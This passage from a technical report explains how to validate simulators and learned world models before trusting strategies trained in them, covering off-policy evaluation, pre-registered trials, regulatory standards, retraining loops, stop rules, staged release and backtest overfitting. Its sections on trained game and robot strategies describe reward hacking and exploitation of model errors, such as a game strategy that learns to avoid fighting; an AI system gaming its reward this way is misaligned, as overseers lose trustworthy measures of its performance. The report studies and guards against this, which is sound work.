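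| Study | Strategies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| Wu and Gao | 7 | 0.852 | 0.28 to 0.98 |

Real results also vary by chance. Zbinden and colleagues ran each surgical strategy ten times per task on the real robot. If a strategy's true success rate is 60%, the rate measured over ten trials has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so two similar strategies can easily rank in the wrong order in the real trials even if the simulator is accurate.

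A larger problem is that the strategies differ widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Let s be the standard deviation of the real success rates and e that of the simulator's errors. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the correlation will be about

s/√(s² + e²)

Suppose e is 5 points. The correlation is 0.98 for strategies ranging from poor to excellent, where s is 25 points, but with the same simulator it falls to 0.37 for slightly different versions of one good strategy, where s is 2 points. An automated search spends most of its time comparing slight variants, so 0.37 is the relevant figure, but the robot studies mostly report correlations closer to 0.98.

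The strategies in these studies were also not trained to score well in the simulator under test, so training could not have fitted them to its errors. A search in the simulator has thousands of opportunities to find those errors, and the strategy it produces may depend on simulator behaviour that the strategies in these studies never triggered.

Suppose a team adds a fourth strategy to the worked example, this one trained inside the simulator. The simulator predicts a success rate of 0.90, but the real rate is 0.30. Adding this strategy lowers the correlation from 0.84 to −0.47 and raises MMRV from 0.067 to 0.375, a change that could not have been predicted from the first three strategies.

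A validation study should therefore include strategies optimised in the simulator, ideally saved at several stages of training. The tests of PrimeSim and WoVR during training did this on a small scale. They are better evidence about optimising strategies in a model than a correlation of 0.98 among strategies that never trained in it.

### Estimates from logged decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* can sometimes estimate a new strategy's real return without running it, using a log of what an old strategy did and what followed. It gives more weight to logged decisions that the new strategy would make more often than the old one.

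Suppose the shop chose its price at random for 100 weeks, charging 8 with a probability of 0.8 and 12 with a probability of 0.2. It now wants to know what it would earn by always charging 12. Each week gets the weight

new strategy's probability of the price charged / old strategy's probability of that price

which is 1/0.2, or 5, for a week at 12 and zero for a week at 8. The estimate is the average of weight × revenue over all 100 weeks. This method, *importance sampling*, is right on average without any model of demand.

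The estimate can be far off in a single log. The shop expects 20 weeks at 12, but by chance there might be 25. If those weeks brought in 850 each, the estimate is 25 × 5 × 850/100, or about 1,063. Dividing by the sum of the weights (125) instead of the number of weeks (100) gives 850. The estimate then usually varies much less from log to log, but this method adds a small bias in short logs.

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model and uses the log to correct it:

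model's prediction + average of weight × (actual result − model's prediction for that decision)

If the shop's model predicts 912 at a price of 12, the estimate is 912 + 25 × 5 × (850 − 912)/100, or about 835. Chance variation in the number of weeks at that price now affects only the correction of 62, not the full revenue. The method is called doubly robust because, in large logs, the estimate is right if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right.

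For a strategy that makes many decisions in a row, the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. If the new strategy always takes an action that the old one took with a probability of 0.2, only about one ten-step run in 10 million will match it. Smaller changes are easier. Suppose the old strategy took its favourite of two actions 80% of the time and the new one takes it 90% of the time. The log is then worth roughly the number of runs divided by the average squared weight. At one step the average squared weight is

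0.9²/0.8 + 0.1²/0.2 = 1.0625

and at ten steps it is 1.0625¹⁰, or 1.83, so 1,000 logged runs are worth about 545 runs of the new strategy. At 100 steps they are worth about two. Newer methods reduce this problem, usually by estimating how often each strategy visits each state, but then their accuracy depends on another learned estimate.

Off-policy evaluation therefore suits short decisions that software makes many times and partly at random, such as which advertisement to show. It cannot evaluate a price of 25, which the shop has never charged. It also requires the old strategy's probabilities, which a human manager does not record. If the manager raised prices during a festival that is missing from the log, reweighting will produce the same error as the demand model.

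When off-policy evaluation applies, it is a stronger check than a correlation among existing strategies because it uses real outcomes to judge the new strategy itself. If the estimate is precise enough, a large gap between it and the simulated return is a good reason not to deploy the strategy. However, choosing the best of 1,000 candidates by their off-policy estimates brings back the optimizer's curse, so the team should choose the strategy using one part of the log and calculate its final estimate from another.

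### A real trial fixed in advance

The most convincing check is to run the chosen strategy in the real environment. Before the trial, the team writes down the strategy, the baseline, the starting conditions, the number of runs, the definition of success and the acceptable reasons for discarding a run. It also records the simulator's forecast and how far short of it the real result must fall for the team to reject the simulation.

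Fixing these decisions before the trial prevents people from adjusting them once they see the results. For example, if a team checks its results five times during a trial and stops as soon as the difference between two equally good strategies passes the usual 5% test, the chance of a false finding is about 14% instead of 5%. Running the two strategies in random order keeps changes in lighting or gripper wear from favouring one of them. Anyone judging the runs should not know which strategy produced them.

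A real trial needs more runs than most robot studies can carry out. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 60% to 70%, a team needs about 350 runs of each strategy. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Safety engineers therefore rely on simulation despite its weaknesses.

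A team can use fewer real runs if it pairs them with simulated ones. Suppose a strategy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. The team then tests it from 50 different starting positions, both on the real robot and in simulation. The real robot succeeds 30 times and the simulated one 36 times, so the simulator overestimates success by 12 percentage points on these positions, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 12, or 58%. If the two outcomes differ in only eight of the 50 pairs, this estimate is about as precise as one from 77 real runs alone. The reduction in real runs is modest, but the method also corrects for the simulator's bias, provided that the 50 positions are typical of those in the larger simulation.

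### Keeping selection and reporting apart

A strategy's reported return should therefore never come from the model, random seeds or data used to select it. Even then, the figure can mislead, and how much depends on what the final test shares with the search.

| Final test | What can still inflate the result |
|---|---|
| The rollouts that the search used | Lucky rollouts, and errors in the model and the judge |
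| New random seeds in the same model | Errors in the model and the judge |
| A second model, trained on separate records | Errors that both models share, for example about actions missing from all the records |
| New real runs of one strategy | Chance alone, if the runs resemble actual use |

A team with 1,000 recorded runs might use 600 to train the world model used in the search, 200 to choose settings such as the strength of the pessimism penalty, and 200 to train or test the method that produces the final performance estimate. Dividing the runs by date, place or robot is safer than dividing them at random, because two runs recorded minutes apart on the same table are so alike that putting them in different groups hardly makes the groups independent.

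The final test stays independent only until the team uses its results to make changes. If a strategy fails and the team changes the penalty and tests again on the same 200 runs, those runs have become part of the selection process. After a few rounds, the team will probably find a strategy that passes, whether or not it is any better than the ones that failed.

Teams that choose between versions of a simulator by their correlation with reality should also report the correlation on strategies and scenes that played no part in the choice. A simulator whose predictions are unrelated to real results has about a 2.5% chance of a correlation above 0.81 on six strategies. If a team tries 20 such versions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.81 is about 40%.

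### What official bodies ask for

Regulators and standards bodies require similar checks before they accept simulation as evidence. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use virtual tests if they show that their simulation tools are credible. The UN's guidelines on validating automated driving take the same approach. Both use five criteria: what the tools can do, how well they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what skills their users need, and whether they suit the system and conditions under assessment. The manufacturer must compare simulated tests with physical ones and state where the simulation stops being valid.

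Banks have worked under similar expectations for longer. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve asked them to compare a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period the developers had not used. It also asked for continued monitoring and for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model and are independent enough to object to it. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority also expects independent validation, under principles it published in 2023.

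NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The first edition, published in 2008, graded several aspects of credibility separately on a scale from 0 to 4. For validation, a model reached level 3 if its results agreed with experiments on the problem of interest, and level 4 only if they agreed with data from the real system in use. Separate grades let readers see weak validation that excellent documentation could obscure in a single average.

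In its 2018 standard for medical devices, V&V 40, the engineering society ASME ties the amount of validation a model needs to risk, which depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that replaces a clinical test of an implant therefore needs far more validation than one that only helps a company pick which of three prototypes to test next.

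Under these documents, a simulation is judged for a stated use, and none sets a general pass mark such as a correlation of 0.9. A manufacturer that validates a driving simulator by replaying journeys driven by its current software has evidence about that software on those roads. Training new driving software in the simulator is a different use, so the manufacturer needs to run physical tests of the new software before relying on the simulated results.

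## Detecting exploitation during training and use, and repairing the model

A real trial gives evidence only about the strategy tested. Training can change the strategy every few minutes, so the evidence soon goes out of date. Repeating the trials is expensive, and a warning based on the model alone would be far cheaper. Two researchers, in single-author preprints from 2026, reach opposite conclusions about whether such a warning exists.

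### A strategy trained in simulated games

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a strategy for a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes of towers. A game involves 206 units and lasts up to 6,000 steps. The strategy controlled all five heroes of one team and played against PufferNet, the strategy that comes with the game.

The world model is small, with 0.66 million adjustable weights, and predicts each unit's position, health and other properties instead of images. Kieto first trained it on 2,000 recorded games played by PufferNet, scripted bots and random players, and hand-wrote the rules for how new units arrive. Kieto then trained the strategy in simulated games of 1,400 steps, more than 90 times as long as the first Dreamer's 15-step rollouts. Kieto used real games to collect data for the world model and to identify the best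 version of the strategy, but never to adjust the strategy's weights.

At first, the trained strategy won no real games. Longer simulated games and a reward for winning raised its win rate on the side called radiant to 1.3%, and using more processors raised it to 5.7%. The model gave too many experience points, which make heroes stronger. Kieto halved the reward for these points and adjusted some smaller rewards, and the win rate rose to 33.7%.

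### Wins that fell without a warning

Training beyond that point repeatedly failed. Two runs, one with six times the learning rate of the other, rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Kieto had to reset them nine times in all. The lower learning rate made each update about a third as large, but that run collapsed in just as few updates.

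The table shows how closely several measures followed real wins during the collapse of the slower run.

| Measure | Source | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Simulation | 0.23 |
| Experience points | Simulation | 0.29 |
| Deaths | Simulation | 0.16 |
| Towers destroyed | Simulation | −0.10 |
| Randomness of the strategy's choices | Simulation | −0.37 |
| Kills | Real games | 0.84 |
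| Deaths | Real games | 0.82 |

The strategy was learning to stop fighting. In real games, kills and deaths both fell, and games ran to the time limit, which counts as not winning. Kieto's explanation is that the model gave heroes too much credit for collecting experience in safety, while the training reward subtracted points for dying, so avoiding fights scored well in simulation.

Some of this may be reward hacking, because a penalty for dying would discourage fighting even in a perfect model. Calculating the training reward in the real games would help separate the two causes. In Kieto's follow-up tests, removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and an anchor prevented it. The penalty therefore seems to be only part of the cause, though Kieto ran each test only once.

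### Errors on the strategy's own games

The original model predicted the right number of tower falls on games like those it had learned from, and 71% of its predictions were correct. To test it in the situations the final strategy reached, Kieto recorded 100 new games played by that strategy and replayed their actions in several versions of the model. None of the versions had trained on these games.

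| World model | Error in hero position | Error in tower health | Predicted tower falls that happened | Predicted falls per real fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8 | 87.0 | 29% | 1.79 |
| Retrained on the strategy's games | 9.7 | 42.7 | 52% | 1.16 |
| Assume nothing changes | 28.5 | 48.8 | – | – |

(The first two columns give errors after 200 steps, with positions in map cells.)

The original model predicted tower health less accurately than if it had assumed no change. It also predicted too many tower falls, which favoured the strategy because tower falls raised the training reward. A test on held-out games from the original records would have missed both problems. However, these figures come from the final strategy's games, so they do not show how large the errors were during the collapse.

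### A Dyna loop held by an anchor

The retraining followed the Dyna loop, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991 in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. MBPO uses the same cycle of acting in reality, retraining the model and using it to improve the strategy. Sutton designed the loop for models that are often wrong, since each round of acting provides new evidence about them.

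Kieto ran four programs at once:

1. One trained the world model without pause, taking a quarter of every batch from the strategy's 100 most recent real games, and released a new version about every seven minutes.
2. One improved the strategy in the latest version of the model.
3. One played the newest strategy in the real game and recorded the results.
4. One tested every new strategy in 60 real games on each side.

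This loop alone did not prevent the collapse, because both failed runs used it. The final run took about three and a half minutes per update. At that pace, a collapse over four to six updates lasts 14 to 21 minutes, long enough for only two or three new versions of the model. The search may have found errors faster than retraining removed them.

For the final run, Kieto dropped the death penalty and added a divergence penalty that held the strategy near an anchor, the best strategy so far. The anchor moved only when a new strategy won at least nine more games out of 300 on fresh random seeds. The run needed no resets, and the anchor moved four times in 69 updates. The final strategy won 421 of 600 radiant games (70.2%) on seeds that had not been used to make any choice, compared with 53.0% for the loop's first run.

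The strategy won no games when it played the other side, called dire. PufferNet also loses every dire game against itself, so the game strongly favours radiant. PufferNet wins all its radiant games in less than half the time, and Kieto does not claim to have beaten it as a player.

In a separate experiment to measure the benefit of retraining the model, Kieto trained the 53% strategy further in fixed copies of the original and retrained models, twice in each. The strategy ended at 49.0% after training in the original model and 58.2% after training in the retrained one, a difference of 9.2 points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7). The full loop gained about 12 points more, which could come from continued retraining of the model, the moving anchor, four times as many processors or more updates.

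The project used about 46,000 real games, 38,000 of them to compare strategies. Computer games are cheap to run, and the cloud computing that Kieto could attribute to the project cost $382. A robot that needed one minute per trial would take about 32 days of continuous operation to complete as many trials. The result shows that a strategy trained on very long rollouts can still work in the real game, but Kieto does not claim that the method reduces the amount of real experience needed.

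### Skills missing from the model

Kieto also compared individual game events in the retrained model with the way the strategy played.

| Event | Predicted events per real event | Trained strategy in real games | PufferNet in real games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | Destroys 10 towers per game | Destroys 6 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 3.3 deaths per kill | 0.8 deaths per kill |
| Stuns | 0.17 | A stun precedes 7% of kills | A stun precedes 26% |
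| Heals | 0.91, but 97% at the wrong time | Reaches 0.13 allies per heal | Reaches 0.83 |

The strategy is good at taking towers, and the model predicts about the right number of towers taken. The strategy takes too many risks, and in the model heroes survive fights that would kill them in the real game. It rarely uses stuns to set up kills, and stuns hardly occur in the model. Kieto concludes that the model's accuracy in each part of the game limits how good a strategy can become at that part.

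This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation. Training also rewarded damage to towers, which could produce some of the same pattern even if the model were accurate. Kieto mentions two facts that fit the explanation less well. The strategy uses abilities about as often as PufferNet, although the model predicts twice as many uses as occur, and the strategy already played in this style before the loop began. A proper test would be to improve the model's stuns and check whether the strategy starts to use them.

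The table also shows a limit of retraining. After the loop had recorded 7,490 games for the model, average accuracy had improved on every measure, but the model still predicted almost no stuns at the right moment.

### A signal said to give early warning

Khassanov (2026) makes the opposite claim in *When the World Model Lies*. He trained DreamerV3, a 2023 agent from the Dreamer line, to move a simulated four-legged robot through a maze with almost no real reward along the way, but the model predicted plenty of reward.

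Khassanov proposes the model's *KL divergence* as a warning signal. DreamerV3 estimates the hidden state of the world before and after each new observation, and the divergence measures how much the observation changed the estimate. Khassanov reports that the divergence falls about 50,000 steps before exploitation appears, with a correlation of −0.91. The table gives his averages over five training runs and the ratio calculated from them.

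| Real steps | Reward in the model | Recorded real reward | Ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 | 0.15 |

These figures do not show that the divergence gives early warning. The model's reward was already 50 times the real one at 100,000 steps. Khassanov suggests starting one repair when the divergence drops below 0.5 and another when the gap between the two rewards exceeds 0.1. Interpolation between the rows puts the gap crossing its threshold just after 100,000 steps and the divergence crossing its own later, at about 150,000.

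The correlation is weak evidence too, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. The number of training steps has a correlation of 0.99 with the gap, so it predicts the gap better than the divergence does. The divergence also falls when a model learns its data well, so a low value may not indicate a problem. Khassanov found almost no gap when the maze gave frequent rewards. If the divergence also fell in those runs, it would have been a false alarm.

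The gap is the more useful signal in his table. Measuring it takes no extra work where an agent already collects real experience, but it requires real rewards, so the model alone cannot provide this warning. His proposed repairs remain largely untested, and the 14-fold reduction he gives for them is a prediction.

### When an internal signal goes quiet

Kieto's claim that exploitation is "invisible from inside the dream" is also too broad. It is based on one collapse and a few measures, none of which estimated the model's uncertainty. Disagreement within an ensemble, for example, might have risen as the strategy changed.

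There is evidence that such signals can work. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals that need no correct answers:

- turning a predicted state into an image and back, and measuring how much it changes
- measuring how much a prediction still moves in the last steps of its calculation
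- repeating the prediction with different random seeds and comparing the results

On about 9,000 held-out recordings, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality. In a maze task, the detector described in *MEND* (2026) still located the incorrectly predicted parts of a scene late in a rollout, when the total error had more than doubled.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) show in *Biased Dreams* how an uncertainty signal can fail. They trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated movement tasks and used disagreement among five extra networks as the signal. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high and soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift into hidden states that the training data covered well, although the simulated body was actually somewhere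 else. Predicted rewards were too high on average, probably because the familiar states often had high rewards.

A video model that shows a cup rising after a missed grasp makes the same kind of mistake. Once the cup is in the air, the scene looks like thousands of successful demonstrations, so the models in an ensemble are likely to agree about what follows. The best time to detect the error is at the missed grasp. A team should therefore log the highest disagreement in a rollout as well as the average, because many ordinary later steps can lower the average.

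Hansen and Wang's recordings lasted only 24 frames and used recorded actions, so no search had looked for strategies that score well in the model. Berger and colleagues simulated 50 steps with the trained strategy choosing the actions, which is closer to how training uses a model. A high internal signal is a good reason to stop and investigate, but real tests should continue even when it is low. If the search already penalises ensemble disagreement, it will favour errors on which the ensemble agrees, so the alarm should use a different signal.

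### Retraining that repairs, and retraining that moves the error

The shop in the pricing example shows how a repair can go wrong. Suppose it has one record for each whole price from 8 to 12, tries the recommended price of 25, and sells nothing. Adding that week and refitting the straight line gives roughly

demand = 131 − 5.2p

and the best price in the new model is about 12.7. Real revenue there is 947, against 912 at a price of 12, so the repair helped. But the model now predicts 69 sales at 12, where the old line correctly gave 76. A straight line cannot fit both the gentle slope at low prices and the sharp fall above 15, so retraining moved some of the error to prices where there had been none. A line that could bend at some price would fit all six records.

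A flexible model can also lose accuracy in familiar situations when new data crowd out the old. *VLAW* (2026) alternates between improving a robot's strategy and retraining the model, mixing new real runs with the original large dataset to keep coverage broad. It also retrains the network that judges success, because a new strategy can exploit that network too.

The choice of new data matters at least as much as the amount. Hansen and Wang adapted their model to ten unfamiliar tasks using 50 runs from each, then planned with it.

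| Source of the 50 runs | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| No new data | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model seemed unreliable | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| People playing freely | 0.362 |

Adding data from random actions made the model's images far more accurate, but the planner scored lower than it did with no new data. The evaluation used only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. A team that judged the repair by image quality would nonetheless have accepted a model that was no better for planning and perhaps worse.

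When new real runs are too dangerous or expensive, people may be able to correct a model by looking at its output. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing a person two simulated runs and asking which is more realistic. The question has to be about realism because someone asked which run is *better* might choose one in which a robot reaches its goal by passing through a wall. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to the run judged more realistic.

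Bhamidipaty and colleagues select runs that start where an ensemble disagrees. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, against 93.2% with randomly chosen starting points. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons from random starting points made the model worse, while targeted ones improved it. A program that knew the true rules gave the answers, so it is not yet known how well people would do. The method would also miss any error that looks realistic.

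Even a well-run loop may do worse than no model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested Dyna-type methods on two collections of similar control tasks that use the same physics engine. The methods did well on one collection, but adding simulated experience significantly lowered performance on most tasks in the other. A team should therefore compare its loop with a strategy trained on the same real data without simulated rollouts. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison for WoVR. With 2,500 real runs per group of LIBERO tasks, WoVR raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%, while training directly on the same number of runs reached 44.6%. They updated their model only once, so a loop can be useful without running continuously.

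After each retraining, a team can test the new model on three sets of held-out runs: the original records, the newest strategy's runs, and runs from earlier strategies. The repair has worked if the error falls on the newest strategy's runs without rising much on the other two sets. Comparing event counts, as Kieto did, then shows whether events are still missing despite a lower average error.

### What to log

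| Quantity | What a change can reveal |
|---|---|
| Simulated and real return of the same version of the strategy | Exploitation, if the simulated return rises and the real one does not |
| The training reward, calculated in real runs | A badly chosen reward, if it rises while real success falls |
| Counts of important events in simulated and real runs | Which part of the model is wrong |
| Behaviour in real runs, such as their length or the number of fights | A change of approach, sometimes visible in fewer runs than a change in success |
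| Model error on the newest real runs, beside the error of assuming no change | A model that has stopped being useful where the strategy now goes |
| Highest and average disagreement, and divergence from the last tested strategy | Movement into unfamiliar territory |
| Age of the newest real data | A broken supply of data |

The last row is there because Kieto's program for collecting games stopped for two hours when a disk filled up. The other programs kept running, so for that time the model trained on games that were no longer recent.

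How often to run real checks depends on how quickly a strategy can go wrong. Kieto's strategies collapsed within four to six updates, so a check after every tenth update could have missed a whole rise and fall. A team that does not know this speed can start by checking after every update and lengthen the interval while the simulated and real returns stay close. It can also run an extra check whenever the strategy has moved a set distance from the last version tested.

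Each check needs few runs if it only has to detect a collapse. At a true success rate of 50%, the result of 60 runs has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall to 25%. Kieto suggests that counting kills and deaths in a few real games could replace most of the games used to choose strategies. These counts would work well for detecting a collapse, but choosing strategies by them is riskier, because it would favour a strategy that fights often and loses.

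### Stop and reset rules

A team should write its rules before training starts and calculate which declines they would miss. Kieto's rule was to reset the strategy to the anchor if it won at most half as many games as the anchor in each of three consecutive checks. If the anchor wins 40 of 60 games, a strategy that is still as good will almost never trigger the rule. But a strategy whose true win rate has fallen from 67% to 40% has less than a 1% chance of winning 20 or fewer games three times in a row. Real wins dipped late in Kieto's final run without triggering the rule.

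A second rule for slower declines would pool the last five checks. Together they cover 300 games, with a standard error below 3 points, so a fall of 10 points is easy to detect. A team needs both rules because pooling would detect a sudden collapse too late.

The rule for moving the anchor can also be too easy to pass. If a new strategy and the anchor both have a true win rate of 60%, and each plays 300 independent games, the new strategy will still lead by Kieto's margin of at least nine wins about 24% of the time. After many candidates have been tested, some will have become the anchor by luck. Kieto's final anchor won 74% of the games used to select it and 70% of the held-out games.

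To reset, a team needs saved copies of earlier strategies, with the matching model version and settings. Keeping all the old data is not enough. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), agents similar to DreamerV3 kept every recording while learning a sequence of tasks. Their world models still predicted the old tasks well, but their strategies could no longer perform them. A reset should also change something, such as adding new data, correcting the reward or strengthening the anchor. Kieto's early runs restarted without an effective remedy and collapsed again.

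### Releasing a strategy in stages

A bad update wastes computing time during training, but after release it can cost money or injure someone. The new strategy should therefore start with little control and gain more only by passing a test at each stage.

Suppose a chain of 100 shops has a new pricing strategy. In the first stage of the release, the strategy calculates prices but no shop uses them. The chain can see how often the strategy proposes prices outside the records. If it proposed a price of 25, the chain would stop the release before losing any money. This stage cannot show how customers would respond to the prices.

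In the second stage, five randomly chosen shops use the new prices for four weeks while the other 95 keep the old ones. Even if the five shops sell nothing, the chain loses only about 5% of its revenue over those weeks. If weekly revenue varies between shops with a standard deviation of 100, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 23 per shop and week, so the chain could detect a loss of 50 to 100. Comparing the groups over the same weeks also removes the effect of a festival or a cold spell that affects every shop.

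The strategy might then go to 20 shops and later to 80. Each stage is a new test, because a competitor who ignores five shops may react to 80. Some harm, such as the gradual loss of regular customers, also takes longer than four weeks to appear, so each stage must last at least as long as the slowest effect that matters. Leaving 20 shops on the old strategy gives up some gain if the new one is better, but it lets the chain tell a failing strategy from a general fall in demand, and it keeps the old prices in the chain's records for the next time it retrains the model.

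The stop rules for each stage should include a limit on harm, such as any injury or a fixed financial loss, that takes effect without waiting for statistical certainty. Temporarily returning to a strategy that already worked usually does little harm, so false alarms are acceptable. For a robot or a vehicle, the fallback must also be safe halfway through an action. Handing a moving car back to an older version of its control software requires evidence that the older version can take over from that position and speed, which its own records may not cover.

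## Markets: backtests, simulated exchanges and people who respond

A chain of shops can learn a lot about a new price by trying it in five shops for a month, but a firm learns much less about a trading strategy from a month of real trading, because returns over such a short period depend mostly on luck. Traders usually judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average annual return above that of a safe deposit, divided by the standard deviation of its annual returns. A strategy that beats the deposit by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. Many investors would be pleased with that, yet the strategy does worse than the deposit in about 16% of years. A firm would have to trade it for about six years to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it beats the deposit at all.

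Firms rely on backtests, in which a computer applies a strategy to past market data and adds up what it would have earned. A backtest can take seconds, so a researcher can try thousands of strategies and keep the best. But the recorded prices don't reflect any reaction to the strategy's own orders, and the traders who set them had not yet seen anyone use the strategy.

### The best of many backtests

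Suppose a firm backtests 100 strategies on five years of data, and all of them have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Measured over five years, the ratio has a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. If the 100 estimates are independent, the optimizer's curse makes the highest one 2.5 standard errors too high on average, so the best-looking strategy shows a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1.

| Worthless strategies tried | Average best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data at which the average best is 1 |
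|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 14.8 |

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, call this backtest overfitting and prove that fairly few tries are enough to produce an impressive result. They add that analysts and academics rarely report how many configurations they tried, so an investor who sees a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 cannot tell whether it came from the only backtest or the best of 100. According to *The rise of quantitative investing*, an essay on the same group's blog, even academic journals often publish backtests without asking for the number of tries.

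### Correcting for the number of tries

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction for both the number of tries and returns that do not follow a normal distribution. It starts by estimating the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce in N independent tries:

S₀ = s × [0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N))]

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the tries, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. As the blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) points out, this approximation assumes that the estimates themselves are normally distributed. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

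Z[(S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − aS + (k − 1)S²/4)]

where Z turns a standard normal value into a probability, S is the winner's measured ratio and T is the number of returns. The skewness, a, is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis, k, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are common. S and S₀ must refer to the same period as the returns, so a researcher with monthly data divides the annual ratios by √12.

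Suppose the best of 100 strategies shows an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months, and s is 0.45, the value luck alone would give. S₀ is then 1.13 a year. With normal returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 78%, well short of the 95% researchers usually want, and the strategy would need a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1.93 to reach 95%. If the returns have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the deflated ratio drops from 78% to 74%.

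The deflated ratio of 78% is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.13 would show less than 1.5 in a five-year sample. The course text *Backtesting and Validation* misinterprets it as the probability of genuine skill, which would also depend on how many of the 100 strategies were good to begin with, and the formula does not include that number. The deflated ratio is a stricter test than it may seem, because the chance that the best of 100 worthless strategies reaches 1.5 is below 10%.

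The number of tries is the hardest input to obtain. A hundred variants of one rule may have no more chance of producing a lucky result than ten independent strategies, and with N = 10 the same result of 1.5 has a deflated ratio of 95%. If the researcher forgot to count 900 earlier attempts, N is 1,000 and the ratio is 54%. A firm that wants to use the measure therefore has to log every backtest automatically, including those abandoned after a glance.

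*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) expresses a similar correction as a *haircut*, a percentage taken off the reported Sharpe ratio. A simple version takes the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme, multiplies it by the number of tries, and converts the product back into a Sharpe ratio. With 100 tries and five years of data, a ratio of 1.5 becomes about 0.8 and a ratio of 2.5 becomes about 2.1. The common rule of thumb of halving every reported ratio is about right in the first case and far too harsh in the second.

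The *probability of backtest overfitting*, which Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu developed, tests the selection procedure instead of the winner:

1. Collect the returns of all the candidate strategies over the same period, and cut the period into, say, 16 equal blocks.
2. Use eight of the blocks to choose a strategy and the other eight to test it. There are 12,870 ways to divide the blocks.
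3. For each division, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the first half of the data and note its rank in the second.
4. Calculate the share of divisions in which the chosen strategy ranks in the lower half.

If all the candidates are worthless, this share is around 50%, because past rank is unrelated to later rank. *Backtesting and Validation* gives a rejection threshold of 5%. The measure uses only ranks, so 100 equally profitable strategies would also score about 50% and fail, although any of them would make money. The measure can also be too favourable. If the researcher designed every candidate after studying the whole period, for instance by leaving out stocks that crashed, none of the blocks is a real test.

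### How backtested strategies did afterwards

Quantopian, a company that closed in 2020, ran a website where amateurs wrote and backtested trading algorithms. In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with their performance on at least six months of later market data. The later results were also simulated, but the amateurs could not have fitted their algorithms to the later data.

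The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and the largest past loss were more informative. Users who ran more backtests had a larger gap between backtest and later results, as expected from overfitting. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation on algorithms not used to train it.

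The figure of 2.5% makes backtests look worse than they are, because six-month results are noisy. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios of the 888 algorithms had a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew every true ratio exactly could explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The link between the number of backtests and the later shortfall is better evidence of overfitting, though users who run many backtests may also differ from others in other ways.

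In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to later share returns, such as a low price relative to a company's book value. For each characteristic, they simulated buying the shares with higher predicted returns and selling short those with lower predicted returns. They then compared the returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of its data and its publication, and after publication.

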